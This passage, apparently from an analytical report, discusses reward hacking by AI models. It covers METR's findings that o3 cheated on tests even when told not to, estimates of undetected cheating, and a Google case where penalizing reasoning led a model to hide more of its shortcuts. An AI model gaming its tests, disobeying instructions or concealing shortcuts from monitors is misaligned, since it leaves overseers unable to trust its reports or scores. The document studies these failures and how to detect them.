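METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the setup differed. Instructions barely helped, as o3 still cheated in most runs of the task in the fourth row when METR told it not to. The table doesn't show that Claude was more honest than o3, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differed, and Chen's agents knew that a monitor would read their code.

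All of these rates count only the cheating that somebody caught. METR tested its detection on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using two methods. An AI monitor found four cases and a check of unusually high scores found three, but only two cases were on both lists. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is

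4 × 3 / 2 = 6

The two methods together found five cases, which suggests that they missed one. Both methods probably find blatant cases more easily, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is very rough with so few cases, but it supports METR's warning that its counts may be much too low.

Anthropic's models seem to have cheated more and then less over successive releases. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the later Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the results, so the comparison may have favored it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said both were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that invite them.

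OpenAI's models, by contrast, cheated more over a similar period. In the same comparison, o3 cheated by far the most, followed by the older o1-preview. METR also had the impression, though it didn't measure this, that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. Competition therefore didn't prevent a leading developer from releasing a model that gamed its tests more than its predecessor did.

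The problem persisted in 2026 despite the improvement Leike reported in January. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent gamed a task after a programmer told it not to. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that Google's new model had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

### What developers changed

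Developers now test for this behavior before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers tests for reward hacking, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Publishing such tests gives customers another measure to compare, though it doesn't make a model safe.

METR warned in 2025 that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could make the cheating harder to detect, because the model can learn to avoid the penalty by cheating less obviously. METR preferred to use the monitor to find and fix errors in the evaluator's scoring, which leaves the model with less to exploit.

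Dragan and Popa describe how Google later ran into this problem when it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

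This case makes falling rates of cheating harder to interpret. A 65% drop might mean that a developer repaired its evaluators or gave the model better motives, but it could also mean that the remaining cheating is harder to detect. Customers would be happy at first either way. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits a market that pushes developers to fix the failures people see, sometimes after a model is on sale, but it doesn't show whether developers also fix the failures people don't see.

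### What would settle the question

Both sides expect obvious failures to become rarer, so a further decline wouldn't show which side is right.

| Observation | If the market hardens evaluators | If the market tolerates weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on private tests run by outsiders | Falls from one generation to the next | Falls only on the developer's own tests |
| Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention | Fall along with the ones it discusses openly | Rise or stay common as open ones disappear |
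| Security flaws and other defects that buyers rarely see | Fall about as fast as visible bugs | Stay common while visible bugs disappear |
| Contracts | Sellers agree to pay for damage from bad answers | Sellers refuse, and customers buy anyway |
| Spending on checks | Keeps up with the size and risk of the tasks | Falls behind as tasks get bigger |
| Known errors in an evaluator | Developers repair them even when scores drop | Developers leave them in when repairs would lower scores |

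Comparing hidden and visible defects would be the most informative. Researchers could give successive models from several developers the same programming tasks, count the bugs an ordinary user would notice, and pay security experts to look for flaws the user would miss. They would need to keep the tasks private and change the experts' methods from time to time so that developers could not train their models against the study.
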